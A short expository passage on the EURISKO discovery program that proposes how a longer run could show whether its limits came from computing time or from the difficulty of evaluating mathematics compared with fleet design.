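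A longer run of EURISKO could help separate these explanations. If EURISKO mainly lacked computing time, it should improve at both fleet design and mathematics. If evaluation was the main obstacle, it should improve much more at fleet design than at mathematics, because simulated battles can score each change to a fleet.
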